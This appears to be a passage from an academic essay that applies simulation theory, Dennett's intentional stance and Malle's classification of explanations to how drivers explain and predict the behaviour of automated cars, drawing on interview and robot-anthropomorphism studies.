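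Better evidence comes from experiments that put predictors closer to the real situation. In one, people watched a video of a man who either chose his lottery ticket or was given it. Those who saw him choose did not predict a higher selling price. In another, by Loewenstein and Adler, people had the advantage of predicting their own behaviour. They examined a mug, imagined owning it and predicted the price at which they would sell it back. Once they owned one, they asked for more than they had predicted.

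A simulationist could still say that imagined ownership isn't enough like real ownership. Stich and Nichols reasonably answer that pretend inputs always differ from real ones in some way, so simulation theorists must specify beforehand which differences matter. Otherwise, no wrong prediction could count against the theory.

Heal replied instead that false beliefs can mislead a simulation at several points. People may feed it the wrong inputs because they are mistaken about the other person. Their own mood may distort it while it runs. Or they may reject its correct answer because a friend has told them something else. Stich and Nichols accepted this and withdrew their claim that ignorance can't affect a simulation. In *Rethinking Co-cognition*, they repeat that sensitivity to what people know is not a useful way to decide between the accounts.

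But they and Heal agreed that such interference probably didn't cause the mistakes about tickets and mugs. She explained the mistakes by saying that simulation covers only rational steps, and that it isn't rational to value a ticket more for having chosen it. Stich and Nichols objected that she was stretching "rational" to fit the results. They pointed to an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky about two travellers delayed by the same traffic jam. One misses his flight by half an hour, and the other by only five minutes because his flight left late. In the experiment, 96% of people said the second traveller would be more upset, although his reaction seems no more rational than the lottery prices.

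Stich and Nichols suggest keeping Heal's restriction without the appeal to rationality. Perhaps some mental processes respond to pretend inputs and others don't, and only experiments can show which. This is more plausible, but it means simulation theory doesn't predict in advance which mistakes people will make. They admit that theory-theory has the same weakness, since any mistake can be explained by a gap in the theory people use.

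The argument also works only if the predictor and the target share the quirk. Mispredicting another person is some evidence against simulation, but a driver who mispredicts a car may have perfectly simulated what a person would do. So for cars, it is more useful to ask whether drivers' predictions vary with their own driving style than whether the predictions are correct.

### Why many researchers combine the two

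Many philosophers and psychologists now think people use both theory and simulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this was the consensus by 2017, although the evidence did not establish how much each contributes. In some hybrid accounts, theory plays the main role and simulation supplements it. In others, including Goldman's and Heal's, the roles are reversed.

One reason to combine theory and simulation is that each does something the other does badly. Someone who knows that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, can infer without simulation that he is happy. But the rule has more exceptions than anyone could list, and people may recognise them by imagining themselves in Jimmy's place. Simulation also needs pretend beliefs and desires to start from, and supplying them often takes knowledge about the other person.

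Some evidence for simulation also comes from people with Huntington's disease, a degenerative brain disorder. They often have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it on other people's faces, but can still recognise it from other visual clues. The philosopher Luca Barlassina concludes that people normally recognise disgust in a face partly by simulating it, and rely on knowledge for the other clues. This is a good argument for a hybrid account of how people recognise disgust, but it doesn't show how they explain decisions, let alone those of a car, which has no face.

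A hybrid account, which combines theory and simulation, suits drivers' explanations well. The Californian could have used her knowledge of cameras to work out what the car might mistake a shadow for, and her own experience of driving to work out what to do about an object in the road. Other explanations need no simulation. The Polestar owner thought that his car had run out of things to sense on an empty road. A person may get drowsy there but doesn't run out of things to sense, so he must have relied on a theory. It was a mistaken theory of machines rather than a theory of minds.

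Unless its defenders specify what each process does, a hybrid account can fit almost any explanation, which makes it hard to test. They could make it testable by proposing that drivers use their knowledge of the car to imagine its view of the situation, then use their own driving habits to reach a decision from that view.

### An experiment with left turns

Assigning people different driving habits at random would be a better test than comparing skilled and unskilled drivers, because skilled drivers probably also know more about cars and about other people's driving. Researchers could have one group practise left turns at a screen and steering wheel until they routinely turned into four-second gaps in traffic, and train another group to wait for seven-second gaps. Half of each group would then read an accurate description of what the automated car's cameras can detect.

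Everyone would watch clips filmed from the driver's seat of an automated car and predict whether the car would turn into a gap of five and a half seconds. If people simulate, those with the four-second habit should expect the car to go and be puzzled when it waits, while those with the seven-second habit should expect it to wait and find that easy to explain. If people rely on a theory, the description should affect their predictions more than the practice does.

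Practice might also change people's theories, because someone trained to wait seven seconds may conclude that good drivers wait that long. Another group should therefore watch recordings of other people's practice turns, which would give them the same information without making them decide anything. If practising changed predictions more than watching did, that would be evidence that people use their own driving decisions to make predictions. The researchers should also avoid suggesting that the car drives better or worse than the participants. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that people who simulate adjust for obvious differences in skill, which could hide the effect.

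The description of the cameras could also test the hybrid proposal. Suppose it says the cameras detect oncoming traffic only within 80 metres, and a clip shows no traffic within that distance. At 50 kilometres an hour, a vehicle just out of range would arrive in a little under six seconds. If people use the description to work out what the car can detect, but their own habits to predict what it will decide, those with the four-second habit should expect it to turn and those with the seven-second habit should expect it to wait. If people use only a theory, and practice has not changed it, the two groups should make the same prediction.

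## What does the intentional stance assume, and where do drivers depart from it?

The left-turn experiment would show how people use a car's situation to predict what it will do. Dennett's proposal does not specify how they do this, so to compare the intentional stance with drivers' explanations, we have to look at what drivers assume about the car and what they conclude.

### Three ways to predict a machine

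Dennett used his chess computer to compare three ways of predicting a machine.

A player who knows a chess computer's program can predict its move by following the program's instructions. Dennett called this the design stance. The player divides the machine into parts with different functions and assumes that each part will do its job. People treat most machines this way, usually without knowing much about how they work inside. They expect a typewriter's bell to ring as the carriage nears the margin, and a match to light when they strike it. An owner who expects the car to hand back control where the lane markings end is also taking the design stance.

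People who take the physical stance predict what an object will do from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. Dennett's examples include a branch that will break when the snow comes and a computer that won't work "with all that flood water in it". In principle, someone could predict a chess computer's moves by tracing the energy through its circuits, but there are far too many variables. In practice, people reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, as the Delft driver did in saying that slush on the radar was to blame. Dennett thought that malfunctions could be predicted only from this stance.

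A player who takes the intentional stance toward a chess computer expects it to make the strongest move. By 1971, this was the best hope of beating the top chess computers, whose moves even their designers could no longer predict from the program. Dennett called the computer's information its beliefs and its goals its desires, but he didn't think the words mattered, because a player who says "information-store" and "goal-specifications" instead will do the same calculation and reach the same prediction.

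People can change stances to suit their purpose. In Dennett's example, a chess computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, the engineer who redesigns it takes the design stance, and the repairman takes the physical stance. A car owner may use all three, taking the intentional stance when supervising the car on the highway, the design stance when picking a new driving profile, and the physical stance when scraping ice off the cameras.

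### Two assumptions

An intentional prediction assumes that the machine will work as designed and that the design is optimal. The second assumption allows the chess player to expect the machine to make the best move. Dennett used "rational" to mean only that the machine has the best design for its goals, given certain constraints and the information it has.

That information can be false. The Delft driver who knew a corner where "the map data is wrong" could still treat the car as rational there, because a sensible driver who trusted that map would make the same mistake. The first assumption fails if a loose cable triggers the brakes. The second fails if every part works but the engineers have made the car wait for much longer gaps in traffic than safety requires. A driver who took only the intentional stance could not foresee either problem.

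Dennett called intentional predictions "very precarious" even when both assumptions hold. The player may not know what information or goals the computer has. Two moves may be equally good, or the computer may be better than the player at finding the best one. Owners who try out a new driving profile face the first difficulty, since they may not know what information or goals the car has.

Dennett recommended the intentional stance where other methods are impractical and there is some reason to think that a system's design is close to optimal. He thought natural selection supplies that reason for living things, because it favours creatures whose beliefs are mostly true and who act sensibly on them. In his 1981 essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) objects that selection often favours false beliefs. An animal that has once fallen ill from a food may do well to treat all similar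 food as poisonous, even if most of it is harmless.

Engineers face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers. A car that often mistakes harmless things for obstacles might be well designed if missing a real obstacle would be much worse. Its owner would then be wrong to assume that a well-designed car has mostly true beliefs about the road.

### A lane change, step by step

Dennett's essay *True Believers*, included in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, sets out the stance as a series of steps. Suppose an automated car is in the right-hand lane of a highway, behind a lorry travelling at 80 kilometres an hour, and the owner has set a speed of 110. The steps are then as follows.

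1. Decide to treat the car as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. Its cameras have a clear view of the lorry and of an empty left lane, and its route has no exit for ten kilometres. It ought to believe all of this.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds. A car for carrying people ought to want to avoid collisions, obey the law and travel at about the speed that its owner chose.
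4. Predict that it will do what its beliefs suggest will get it what it wants. It will move into the left lane.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong that summarises the essay, gives Dennett's rule of thumb for the second step: the predictor should ascribe to the system a belief in every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. The cameras also register the colour of the lorry, but the car has no use for that, so the predictor can ignore it. The rule doesn't cover false beliefs, which are often what the driver of a misbehaving car wants to know about.

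Now suppose the car's exit is only 600 metres away. Overtaking the lorry would take perhaps 18 seconds and 500 metres of road, so the car could just manage it. It could also stay behind the lorry for less than half a minute. The rational choice depends on how the car weighs a few seconds against the risk of missing the exit, and the recipe doesn't specify that weighting.

Dennett conceded that the intentional stance yields a decision in many cases but not all. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, thinks it leaves more cases undecided than Dennett allowed, because Dennett never defined rationality. He quotes Dennett: "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say." Two people could therefore take the intentional stance towards the same car and make different predictions.

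Drivers have opinions about how a car should balance its goals. Nordhoff and De Winter report that the Delft drivers switched the automation off partly because of unwanted lane changes, some of which they describe as too aggressive and others as too conservative. A driver who complains of either may agree with the car about the facts and the goals, and disagree only about how much each goal should count.

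### What carries over from people to machines

Dennett imagined travelling to a distant planet whose inhabitants move about and multiply but are otherwise as unlike human beings as possible. A visitor could still take the intentional stance towards them by working out what threatens them, what they need and what they can sense. Dennett admitted that this was a sort of anthropomorphism, but called it "conceptually innocent". The visitor borrows only the ideas of rationality, perception and action from human life, without assuming that the creatures share any human "foibles, pleasures, or outlooks". The creatures wouldn't need eyes to perceive things, and Dennett suggested that they might use radar, as some automated cars do.

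The intentional stance covers much less than folk psychology, which also includes feelings and character. Thellman and Ziemke warn against equating the two, using a distinction from Dennett's *Two Contrasts* (1991). On their reading, the stance is the craft of using beliefs and desires to predict and explain behavior, and folk psychology is how people talk about that craft.

The University of Hong Kong's *Dennett's Response to Eliminativism*, a set of course notes, compares this craft with the way people handle physical objects. People jump back when water runs towards the edge of a table, but stay put if the table has a raised lip. They react quickly and usually correctly without needing to be able to state any physics, although a siphon can fool them. A driver might likewise predict a car's behaviour well without being good at explaining how they do it. Interviews record what drivers say,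 so they are better evidence about folk psychology than about the craft.

### "He must not have seen"

One habit of drivers closely matches Dennett's account. He observed that when a prediction about someone fails, people first suppose that the person lacked some information ("he must not have heard") or cared more about something else, and only then doubt that the person is rational.

The man whose Tesla stopped at the crest of a hill did this when he concluded that it couldn't see the road. A woman in Washington State told Perry and Ammari that her Tesla did badly in fog because its sensing relies on light. She could explain the problem by the information the car lacked, without finding any fault in how it decided.

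The Virginian complained that his car slowed down too late when leaving the highway, and he thought that "it should read the 35 mile an hour speed limit coming up". His "should" matches the "ought" in the recipe. Given where the car was and what it was for, it ought to have known the limit.

Theory-theorists, like Dennett, expect people to save an explanation by changing the beliefs they ascribe. Dennett adds that people doubt a person's rationality last, but Stich disagrees. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich assumes that the boy is bad at sums, not that he wants to cheat him or believes that a quarter is worth 23 cents. Stich thinks people look for strange beliefs or hidden motives mainly when they can't imagine making the mistake themselves.

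Drivers' remarks fit Stich's version slightly better. Nobody with a clear view of the road would stop at the crest of a hill, so when the car did, the owner looked for information it was missing. Drivers know from experience that left turns across traffic are hard, and the New Jersey owner thought his car lacked a skill there, as the boy lacks skill at sums. But the interviews don't record which explanation came to mind first, so they can't settle the question of order.

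### Malle's four kinds of explanation

To see what else drivers put into their explanations, we need more categories than "beliefs and desires" and "everything else". Malle has developed a finer classification for explanations of people, and *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) describes three of its categories.

When people explain an action by giving the agent's reason, they assume that the agent had that reason in mind when deciding to act and that it made the action sensible. It would be odd to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped her paint her room if she didn't know he had helped. It would be just as odd to say that a car waited to let a cyclist pass if it had not detected the cyclist.

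The causal history of a reason is whatever led the agent to have it, such as upbringing, culture or personality. The agent may be unaware of this history. A mere cause explains unintended behaviour. Malle's wider theory adds enabling factors, which explain how someone managed to do what they intended. The car examples below paraphrase or extend what drivers said.

| Kind | Explaining a person | Explaining a car | Part of the intentional stance? |
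|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well | It drifted because it thought the lane was very wide | Yes |
| Causal history of a reason | Kim didn't vote because she is lazy | It hesitated because the engineers made it extra cautious | No |
| Enabling factor | Anne finished the marathon because she had trained | It noticed the hidden pedestrian because its sensors reach further than human eyes | Only as a limit on what the agent can know or do |
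| Mere cause | Anne was nervous because she wanted to do well | It stopped working because slush covered the radar | No |

Anne's wish to do well is her reason for studying, but it is only a cause of her nervousness, because she didn't decide to be nervous. So an explanation can mention a mental state without giving a reason.

Reason explanations and the intentional stance both connect an action to beliefs and desires that make it rational. The other three kinds of explanation fall outside the stance or are borderline cases, and drivers use all three.

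Malle and colleagues also distinguish two ways of giving the same reason. Someone can say that a woman went to a café "because she thinks they have the best cappuccino", or leave out "she thinks". This choice makes no difference for Dennett, since the prediction stays the same, but it can matter a good deal to a listener. When the Delft driver said that "the car thinks the lane is very wide", the word "thinks" showed that the driver knew the car was wrong.

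### Explaining afterwards

Dennett's recipe ends in a prediction, though he meant people to use the stance for explanation too. Most of the remarks in the interviews are about something that had already happened, which is easier to explain than to predict. As Datteri points out, someone who already knows what a robot did can look for beliefs and desires that make the action rational. Someone predicting has no known action to guide that search.

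The man who suggested that phantom braking might come from the illusion of a hole already knew that the car had braked, so he could attribute to it a belief that would explain the braking.

Drivers often make predictions without mentioning beliefs or desires. An owner in Georgia told Perry and Ammari that he avoided Autopilot on busy days along a boardwalk, when there was "a wedding every 500 feet" and people kept crossing the street. He evidently expected trouble there. He may have been thinking of what the car could see, as Perry and Ammari assume, but a bad experience in a crowd would have been enough to make him expect it. The interviewers asked about unexpected behaviour and how owners dealt with it, so the proportion of explanations to predictions in the transcripts is weak evidence of the proportion in daily driving.

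An experiment suggests that people may also treat harmful and helpful behaviour differently in explanation and prediction. In *Exploring how harming and helping behaviors drive prediction and explanation during anthropomorphism*, Harris, van Etten and Gimenez-Fernandez (2020) showed 15 short animations of geometric shapes to 92 people, most of them Dutch. In five, a circle helped a square, for example to climb a staircase or escape from a box. In another five, a pentagon got in the square's way, and in the rest the shapes moved at random. After each clip, people described what they had seen, then rated how likely the shape was to help or hinder another shape in future.

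Harris and colleagues counted words that attributed emotions, intentions, human actions or relationships to the shapes. Such words made up about 7% of descriptions of harm and 5% of descriptions of help, but were almost absent from descriptions of random movement. Predictions showed the opposite pattern, with future help averaging 2.69 on a five-point scale and future harm 2.61. They conclude that people anthropomorphise harmful behaviour more than helpful behaviour when explaining it, but less when predicting it.

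The result for explanation is the more convincing of the two because the researchers measured it in people's own words, although a story about obstruction may simply offer more occasions for words like "angry" and "enemy". For prediction, they measured only how likely people thought an action was. The circle always helped and the pentagon always hindered, so people could predict what each would do from its shape alone, without crediting it with a mind. After watching the circle help, they rated the same kind of help about 3.5 points more likely than the corresponding harm, a far larger gap than the difference of 0.08.

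Nobody has repeated this experiment with cars. If the result for explanation carries over, drivers should use more mental words for a car that brakes dangerously than for one that changes lanes smoothly. The Swedish participants saw slightly more intention in a driverless car's undesirable behaviour than in a human driver's, which hints at the same pattern. If drivers do this, interview transcripts may make them seem more inclined to ascribe minds to cars than they usually are, because interviewers mostly ask about problems.

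### Hesitation, mood and character

Dennett's method for predicting a rational agent's behavior is to assume it will choose the best action, but the method doesn't cover how long the choice takes. A chess player doesn't need to know that to predict a computer's move. On the road, the delay can matter more than the decision, because a left turn that is safe now may be dangerous three seconds later. The New Jersey owner who called his car "hesitant" was describing this kind of delay.

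Some words for character can be translated into Dennett's terms, because he allowed goals to have different weights. A "conservative" car may be one that gives a lot of weight to avoiding collisions and little to saving time. The Tennessee owner who chose "Mad Max" for lane changes also set the car to drive 5% above the speed limit. He could describe both settings as changes to what the car wants and how strongly it wants it, and predict its behaviour from that description.

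Panic is harder to translate into beliefs and desires, because a person who panics acts less rationally than these would justify. The Delft interviewee who said that the car "starts panicking" was not describing the car's reason for slowing down. In Malle's scheme, an emotion such as panic can be a mere cause or part of the causal history of a reason.

Traits often belong there too. In an example from Knobe and Malle, a mother, Jessie, punishes her son. Her tyrannical character may well have led her to do it, but she would hardly have reasoned that she should punish him because she was a tyrant. She might instead have reasoned that she should punish him because he broke the window. Likewise, someone who says that a car stopped because it is timid is explaining why the car reasons as it does, or why it behaves as it does without reasoning at all, rather than describing its reasoning.

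### Mental words for an irrational car

Dennett thought that people give up the intentional stance if someone becomes too unpredictable. As the person's known failures of rationality pile up, intentional predictions take more work and become less certain, until the predictor stops assuming that the person is rational at all. Predictors who have watched the person for long enough can switch to a kind of design stance and rely on known patterns of response. Dennett gave the example of an asylum attendant who manages a patient who always does the opposite of what people suggest.

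Many drivers change their behaviour in this way. They learn where the car fails and switch off the automation beforehand, as the Delft driver did at the corner where the map was wrong. But they often still say that a car "decides" to brake at random, or that it "got confused" and entered the oncoming lane, when by Dennett's account they should describe a fault.

Dennett was less strict in *True Believers*. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, he thought that the predictor "starts with the ideal of perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances dictate". This allows a driver to treat a car as slightly confused, but Dennett set aside the question of how to interpret serious irrationality.

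Stich argues that ordinary belief-desire talk has no such limit. An astronaut may send his spacecraft into a spin because he miscalculated, or because he forgot about the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. Both explanations make sense, and both ascribe beliefs to someone who failed to reason well from them. A driver could likewise say that the car saw the oncoming lane but failed to take it into account.

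Drivers can do this without contradiction because, as Datteri argues, ascribing mental states is different from ascribing rationality. Someone who believes that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to recharge, and that it thinks its docking station is in the kitchen, still needs a further assumption to predict what it will do. They can assume that it will do whatever is most rational, as Dennett recommends, or they can rely on a rule, such as "if it wants to recharge and thinks that the station is in a certain room, it turns towards that room". Such rules can also be silly. An observer might have learned that under certain conditions the machine turns away from the station, or spins round once and stops.

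Datteri tentatively calls this a "mentalistic design stance". In this stance, beliefs and desires work like the parts of a machine. He thinks ordinary people may well see robots this way, though he presents this as a matter for experiment. The stance fits several of the drivers' remarks. "If it thinks the lane is wide, it moves to the middle" and "if it takes a shadow for an object, it brakes" are useful rules about a car, whether or not what the car does is rational.

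Existing questionnaires can't distinguish this attitude from Dennett's. In the best-known one, by Marchesi and colleagues, people look at 34 picture stories about a humanoid robot called iCub. In one story, the robot leans towards the cards of an opponent who is looking away. People move a slider between two descriptions, that it was trying to cheat and that it was briefly unbalanced. Someone who chooses cheating has ascribed an aim to the robot but hasn't said whether they expect it to pursue that aim sensibly.

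Datteri points to an experiment with one-year-olds as a possible model for a better test. Gergely and colleagues repeatedly showed one group of infants a ball that took a curved path around an obstacle to reach its goal. Another group saw the same curved path, but the obstacle was not in the way. The researchers then removed the obstacle. The infants who had seen the ball avoid it were more surprised when the ball took the old curved path than when it went straight, even though they had only seen it take the curved path before.

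Researchers could show drivers a car that swings wide around a parked lorry, then ask what it will do once the lorry has gone. Drivers who consider the car rational should expect it to go straight. Those who have only learned that the car swings wide on that stretch of road should expect it to do so again, even if they describe the car in mental terms.

### Glitches and decisions together

Drivers also combine mental and mechanical causes in one explanation. The Californian who disliked "Chill" told Perry and Ammari that her car sometimes had a glitch at roadworks, perhaps because the lane markings were unclear or had disappeared. In such places it would "just be like, nope, your turn". She describes a malfunction and a road condition, but she also gives the car words with which it refuses to go on.

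This departs from the intentional stance less than it seems to. Dennett thought people could switch stances without inconsistency, and an intentional explanation can also include a mechanical cause if that cause explains what the agent didn't know. Missing lane markings, like fog, can keep a car from detecting its lane, and a rational agent that can no longer see its lane may well hand over control to someone who can.

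A glitch doesn't fit the intentional stance, because it produces the behaviour without involving anything the car believes or wants. Someone who blames a glitch and also says the car refused has given two competing explanations, unless the glitch caused the loss of information that led to the refusal. The driver didn't say which she meant, and she didn't need to in order to decide to take the wheel. The people who wrote explanations for Gyevnar and colleagues combined different types of explanation just as freely.

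### Blame and excuse

Drivers can also use an explanation to assign blame. The Californian had read about an accident that Tesla blamed on the driver, who had set the car's following distance to "one", the closest setting. She thought the same setting was necessary where she lived, because otherwise "people are cutting in front of you all the time". She and Tesla disagreed about whether the driver's choice was reckless, even though they could agree completely about what the car perceived and wanted.

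The Tennessee owner found it "slightly scary" when his car handed back control unexpectedly, but he excused it because "it is still a beta" (a test version). The New Jersey owner blamed his car's hesitation on the engineers' precautions. Both looked beyond the car to the people who made it, and so to the causal history of its behaviour, whereas Dennett's method goes no further than the car's own beliefs and desires.

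Stich's deeper objection is that blame and excuse often depend on how well someone could have been expected to reason. He imagines Oscar, a safety engineer who failed to prevent an explosion. Oscar's data logically implied that the plant was in danger, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later, which gives Oscar an excellent excuse. Yet a perfectly rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so if we treat Oscar as one, we have to say that he knew the plant was in danger.

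Suppose an automated car hits a pedestrian who steps out from between parked vans. If the vans hid her from the cameras, the car lacked information, and we can say so from the intentional stance. If the cameras showed her walking towards the gap and the car failed to work out where she was going, it reasoned badly. An investigator would want to distinguish these cases, since only the second is a fault in the software's reasoning. Anyone who treats the car as perfectly rational has to describe both as missing information.

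### An ideal or a description?

A defender of Dennett can reply that he set out to improve folk psychology, not to describe how people talk. In an essay that Stich quotes, Dennett aimed to keep "the parts of folk psychology worth caring about" and distinguished this project from an "anthropological" study, which would record whatever people believe about minds, however misguided. In 1971, he had already compared the stance with game theory and economics, which assume ideal players but still predict real people fairly well because people come close enough to the ideal. On this view, a driver who says that a car panicked doesn't refute Dennett, just as a careless shopper doesn't refute economics.

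This reply protects the stance as a method of prediction but weakens it as a model of what drivers say. If drivers' explanations can't be evidence against the stance, they can't be evidence for it either, and that includes the close match at the crest of the hill.

The reply also depends on what is worth caring about. For Stich, this includes being able to say that someone made a mistake, had an excuse or learned to reason better. A driver's needs vary with the moment. An owner with a lorry ahead and the exit coming up may need only a rough idea of what the car will do next. When the same owner later writes to the manufacturer or an insurer, an account that stops at the car's beliefs and desires leaves out the engineers who chose its sensors and the person who chose "Mad Max".

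## Do drivers believe that the car has a mind?

An owner might write to the manufacturer that the car braked under a bridge because "it thought the shadow was a wall". The engineers could start looking for a fault in how the software handles shadows without asking whether the owner believes that cars have thoughts. They couldn't tell from the sentence, because the owner could mean at least four things by it.

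### Four readings of one sentence

The owner may mean the remark literally. People usually mean what they say, and this owner may act on the remark by switching the system off before the next bridge. The literal reading is also less naive than it sounds, because a belief need not be conscious. If shadows cause a state that makes the car brake, that state plays at least part of the role of a belief under Lewis's definition. An owner can accept this and still deny that the car feels anything.

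A driver who says the car "thought" a shadow was an obstacle may be using shorthand for something like "the software classified the shadow as an obstacle", rather than claiming that the car has a mind. Thellman and Ziemke quote the computer scientist John McCarthy, who wrote in 1979 that a reasonably brief statement of what we know about a machine's state "may require ascribing mental qualities or qualities isomorphic to them" (qualities with the same structure). Most owners don't know the technical description, and another driver can learn from the short version what to watch for.

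A third possibility is that drivers are pretending, as a parent does when giving a teddy bear opinions. This best explains the lines that drivers write for their cars, such as "Should I go?" and "nope, your turn", since presumably none of these drivers believes that the car thought those words in English. Drivers can still convey information this way, as "nope, your turn" implies that the car stopped driving itself.

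Finally, the owner may just be using a stock phrase. Tesla's manual, for example, describes the car's computer as making decisions. People can say that a phone thinks it is in another city, or that a printer refuses to print, without having or even pretending to have an opinion about whether these machines have minds, and they would have to work one out if somebody asked.

### What small words give away

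If people thought robots were mindless, we might expect them to explain a robot's actions differently from a person's. In *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, De Graaf and Malle (2019) studied how people explain what robots do. Thellman and de Graaf cite this study in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* as evidence that people spontaneously use the same explanatory tools for robots as for humans.

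One of these tools is the choice, described by Malle, between mentioning a mental state and leaving it out. Even someone who says only that a robot went shopping "because the fridge was empty" has probably inferred something about what the robot knows, since the robot couldn't go shopping for that reason without registering that the fridge was empty.

In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) counted how often people expect a robot to explain its actions in anthropomorphic terms. They showed each of 180 people in Britain a picture of one of three household robots: a Toyota machine with a gripper arm, the small humanoid Nao, or Nadine, which looks almost exactly like a woman. Each person read descriptions of ten chores and wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give for each. Kopecka and Such classed 64% of explanations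 as anthropomorphic for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. Nearly all the anthropomorphic explanations referred to perception, desire or thinking. Of the 1,800 explanations collected, only four mentioned a feeling and two a choice between alternatives.

The 64% figure, striking for a machine that scores under 10 out of 100 for human likeness, depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They counted "The fridge was empty" as anthropomorphic because it implies perception, and "To keep the plant healthy" because it implies a desire. They counted an answer saying that darkness had triggered the sensors as non-anthropomorphic, although it also describes a robot responding to its surroundings. Participants were also writing lines for the robot to say, and people can expect a machine to talk about what it wants without thinking that it wants anything.

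People talked about sensors and scanning more often with the Toyota robot than with the other two. Kopecka and Such suspect that people choose such words to avoid treating the robot as a person. A car looks no more like a person than the Toyota robot does, so drivers may choose such words for the same reason. For example, the Washington State owner said that her Tesla lacked "the appropriate input" when she could have said that it couldn't see.

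### Describing a mind, then denying it

*How people anthropomorphize robots* (Fussell, Kiesler and colleagues, 2008) compared what people say about a particular robot with what they say about robots in general. Participants saw a photo and read transcripts of a health interview, in which the interviewer was a robot or a human and was polite or impolite. They summarised the interview in their own words and marked adjectives as true or false of the interviewer. Later they answered a survey on whether a robot interviewer would have moods, attitudes and feelings. The summaries and true-or-false answers showed substantial anthropomorphism, but the survey showed very little.

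The survey answers are weaker evidence against the literal reading than they seem. People apparently disowned what they had just said, but the survey asked about moods, attitudes and feelings, and a person can consistently say that a robot was rude and deny that it was in a bad mood. Participants who had read the robot's interview also anthropomorphised more in the survey than those who had read the human's. If a single transcript can shift people's general opinion of robots, a year of commuting in an automated car might shift it further.

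The answer also depends on which mental states the question is about. Thellman and Ziemke report that Gray, Gray and Wegner found people willing to credit robots with memory and planning, but not with fear, pain or pleasure. In Sytsma and Machery's experiments, by contrast, people accepted that a robot could see the color red or smell a banana, and denied it only states that are pleasant or unpleasant to have, such as pain and anger. On either view, a driver could mean "it saw the shadow" literally and "it got mad at me" as a joke.

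In 2014 experiments by Brian Fiala and colleagues, which Thellman and Ziemke summarise, people could say that a robot "knew" the location of a box or that it "identified" the location. They preferred "identified", the less obviously mental verb. We would expect this if "knew" is shorthand that people drop when they have a more exact word. But people have also heard all their lives that robots don't have minds, and may have picked the answer that sounded correct. "Identified" may also imply a mind, since witnesses identify suspects. Still, the result suggests that some drivers say "thought" because nobody has offered them a better verb.

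### Is the car a kind of puppet?

The psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer developed the pretence reading into a theory of social robots, which are built to talk and keep company with people. They propose that people treat such a robot as a depiction of an agent, much as they treat a ventriloquist's dummy. The audience sees wood and cloth and imagines the cheeky boy it depicts. People can argue with the boy while knowing that the ventriloquist is responsible for what he says. Similarly, someone can chat with a robot's character while knowing that the robot is a machine and holding its makers responsible for what it does.

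Critics can object that people often respond to robots at once, with no sign of having set up a game of make-believe, and that a small child may not know there is a game. Clark and Fischer have a fair answer to the first point, because people also become absorbed in films without deciding to. The objection that robots act in the real world is harder to answer. If a robot drops a cup, the cup really breaks, whereas a puppet murdered in a show does not really die. Malle and Xuan Zhao's published reply separates the claim that robots are depictions from the claim that people see them as depictions. The two claims need different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

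The theory fits cars badly. A car has no face, and when it stops for a pedestrian, it actually stops rather than portraying a driver stopping. Tesla comes closest to offering a character with its "Mad Max" setting, which shares its name with a film hero, but the Tennessee owner saw it as a menu option.

Pretence doesn't need a depiction, though. A child can pretend that a marble is a toy block's mother, even though nobody designed the marble to portray one. Drivers can likewise make up a character for a car that has none. Pretence is a plausible account of a story that a driver tells afterwards, but it is less convincing for the Delft driver who explained that the car "thinks the lane is very wide" and switched the system off, because that driver relied on the explanation as a fact about the car.

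### Attributing a belief without believing in it

In their Donald Duck example, Thellman and Ziemke assume that people can attribute anger to him without believing that he is angry. In 2025 Datteri questioned whether this makes sense. In his view, attributing a belief to a robot means believing that the robot has it. People can say things non-literally, but it isn't clear how anyone could believe something non-literally. So someone who says that the car thought the shadow was a wall, but doesn't believe the car had that thought, has not attributed a thought to it. That person must believe something else about the car, or nothing in particular.

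Datteri then classifies the possibilities with labels from the philosophy of science. A realist believes that the robot has the mental state, and an eliminativist believes that it doesn't. A fictionalist believes that it has the state only within a story, and an agnostic has no belief either way. He also divides the shorthand reading into two. A reductionist thinks the remark is apt because of something non-mental in the machine, such as an object detector that outputs "apple" and not "banana". An instrumentalist merely assumes the mental state to predict what the machine will do, as a mathematician may assume a premise for a proof.

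If engineers found that nothing in the software had registered the shadow as an obstacle, a reductionist owner would have been wrong about the car, while an instrumentalist owner would care only whether assuming that the car believed there was an obstacle had predicted the braking.

Datteri acknowledges that his argument depends on his definition of "attribute". Anyone who uses the word more loosely, to mean describing a car as if it had a belief, can still separate what people attribute from what they believe. But they can't then treat a driver's description as proof that the driver thinks the car has a belief, a mistake that researchers who work from transcripts and questionnaires can easily make.

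### Why it may not matter for prediction, and where it may matter

A driver can predict what the car will do without settling whether it really believes anything, just as Dennett's chess player could with the computer. Two owners might approach a bridge in bright sun, one convinced that the car has beliefs and the other regarding this as a handy way of talking. Both reason that the car will take the shadow for a wall, that it avoids walls, and that it will therefore brake. This prediction depends on what the car is taken to believe and on the assumption that it acts sensibly on that belief, and the owners agree on both.

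However, an owner who thinks that the car really has beliefs may expect more of it than the other owner does, such as remembering the bridge or understanding what other people are thinking. Thellman and de Graaf describe an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a person trying to trick a robot called Pepper by moving a ball from one cup to another while the robot looked away. The 19% of viewers who explained the robot's behaviour by saying it believed the person was deceiving it were less willing than the others to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task. The experiment didn't test whether they meant this explanation literally, but it suggests that people who credit a machine with extra mental states also treat it differently. A driver who assumes that the car understands a cyclist's wave could wait too long to brake.

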